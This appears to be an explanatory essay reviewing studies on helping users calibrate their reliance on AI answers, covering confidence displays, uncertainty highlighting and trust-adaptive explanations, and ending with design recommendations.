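Telling people that a model makes mistakes is easy, but it doesn't help them decide which answers are wrong. Bo, Wan and Anderson found this problem with several interventions for users of language models, which reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate. A more specific warning is more likely to help. If the clerk knows that the model tends to drop the borrow at the leading digit, he or she can check the subtractions that need that borrow and accept the others. But someone has to discover this tendency first and update the warning when the model changes.

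*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested six aids, including a confidence level for each AI answer, in an experiment on choosing meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants each answered 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after also seeing one of the aids. The AI answered about 78% of the questions correctly.

Before seeing any aid, people were poor at telling good AI advice from bad. They dropped 46% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected 42% of their wrong answers when it was right. The aids were a written explanation, labelled regions on the photographs, confidence levels, a request for people to estimate their own confidence and the AI's, questions written by the AI, and a chart comparing the AI's record with the person's.

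Showing confidence levels had the most consistent results. Accuracy improved (p = 0.004), and people became better at following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. The labelled photographs, a simple visual explanation, did not significantly change trust (5.33 before and 5.06 after, on a rating scale), although people rated the system as more reliable. The paper is inconsistent about whether the photographs improved accuracy, reporting a significant gain in one place and none in another.

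Average trust fell slightly with all six aids, but only one drop was statistically significant. The paper's table lists that drop under the chart, while the text reports it for the AI's questions. Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault when more than a fifth of the advice is wrong. For example, one participant had good reason to trust the AI less after noticing that it kept mentioning pizza when there was none on the plate.

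The comparison is also weak because only 18 people used each aid and nobody answered a third time without one, so part of any improvement could come from looking at the meals again. In the carbohydrate experiment, people who saw a confidence figure did no better than people who saw only the explanation. Before showing such figures to anyone, a developer can test whether they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

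A tool can also mark individual words as uncertain. *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, by Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues, presents and evaluates eight visual conventions for these marks in summaries for intelligence analysts. What the mark measures probably matters more than how it looks. A word's low probability may reflect uncertainty about a fact, or merely a choice between equally good words. In a computer program, for example, a model may split the probability between "total" and "sum" as a variable name, though both are correct.

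For code, a tool could instead use a second program to predict which parts a programmer is most likely to edit, and highlight those. This is closer to what the programmer needs to know, because it should highlight a likely bug but not a harmless choice of name. The prediction could also be wrong, and people might stop checking the other lines. According to Kim and colleagues, earlier experiments with language models found that only some ways of communicating uncertainty help people rely on the models appropriately.

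### Adapting to the user's trust

Most of these remedies treat every user alike, although one person may be too trusting and another too suspicious. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried giving these two kinds of user different support. Their participants were university graduates answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, people gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

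Doctors' trust in the AI affected whether they accepted its diagnosis. When they disagreed with a wrong diagnosis from the AI, they switched to it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The adaptive system therefore showed an argument for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Most tests simulated the AI, but one used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, with 30 people in each group. The model answered each question ten times and recommended the most common answer. When trust was low, users saw the reasoning from an attempt that had reached that answer, and when trust was high, they saw the reasoning from an attempt that had reached the other answer, if any had.

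| | No adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice followed, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Sum of the two kinds of error, at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Correct final answers, at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These figures cover only the cases in which the person and the model disagreed at first. The third row shows whether people became more selective, because

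underreliance + overreliance = 1 − (right advice followed − wrong advice followed)

The gap between following right and wrong advice therefore grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points. A system that only made people more doubtful would not widen this gap.

The way the system found objections may have contributed. Llama could produce an argument for the other answer only if it had sometimes given that answer, which should happen more often when the model is uncertain. In the fact-checking study, by contrast, GPT-3.5 had to produce arguments for both sides of every claim.

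Showing the same explanations all the time worked less well. In one set of science questions, people with low trust rejected correct advice more often when they always saw supporting arguments, perhaps because they had seen too many convincing arguments for wrong answers. A ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a message saying that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

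The results are promising, but the groups may differ in more than the support they got. The researchers compared moments of high or low trust, and the support itself can affect who has them. People with persistently low trust also contributed a disproportionate share of the low-trust cases.

This would also be difficult to use in a product. Chatbots usually have neither the correct answers nor a trust rating after each problem, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer trust well from behaviour. Their best method's estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with the reported ratings, and no method detected very high or very low trust well.

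The system also withholds objections to its answer from people who already distrust it, and shows them an argument for it instead. That may help if the answer is usually right. But a company could use the same method to win over customers whose distrust is justified, so users should at least be able to open both arguments.

### Choosing a remedy for the reader

If readers can easily check the answer, the display should show them the check. For the warehouse problem, it could add the shipped boxes back to the answer and show that the total is wrong. A program should compute this sum, because a model that made the original mistake might make another. It is also reasonable to ask these readers for their own answer first, since they can produce one. Showing them arguments for and against the answer adds little and may make them doubt a correct solution.

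When checking takes effort, the best option is usually a link to a source, preferably to the exact sentence that supports the claim. Since most people in the experiment never clicked, a designer could try printing that sentence beside the answer, with the model's own explanation collapsed below. Highlighting contradictions could show readers where to start checking. Making readers pause is easier to justify for a drug dose than for a trivia question, and the pause should come with something to examine.

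Some readers can't check the answer even with effort. An argument written by the model gives them nothing they can test, and a pause gives them no extra knowledge. They need to know how often the model is right on similar questions, or to see a confidence level that someone has compared with its actual errors. If accepting a wrong answer would do much more harm than rejecting a right one, showing arguments for and against may still be worthwhile to make readers more cautious, even though they will also reject some right answers. For a serious decision, it is safer to send the answer to someone who can check it.
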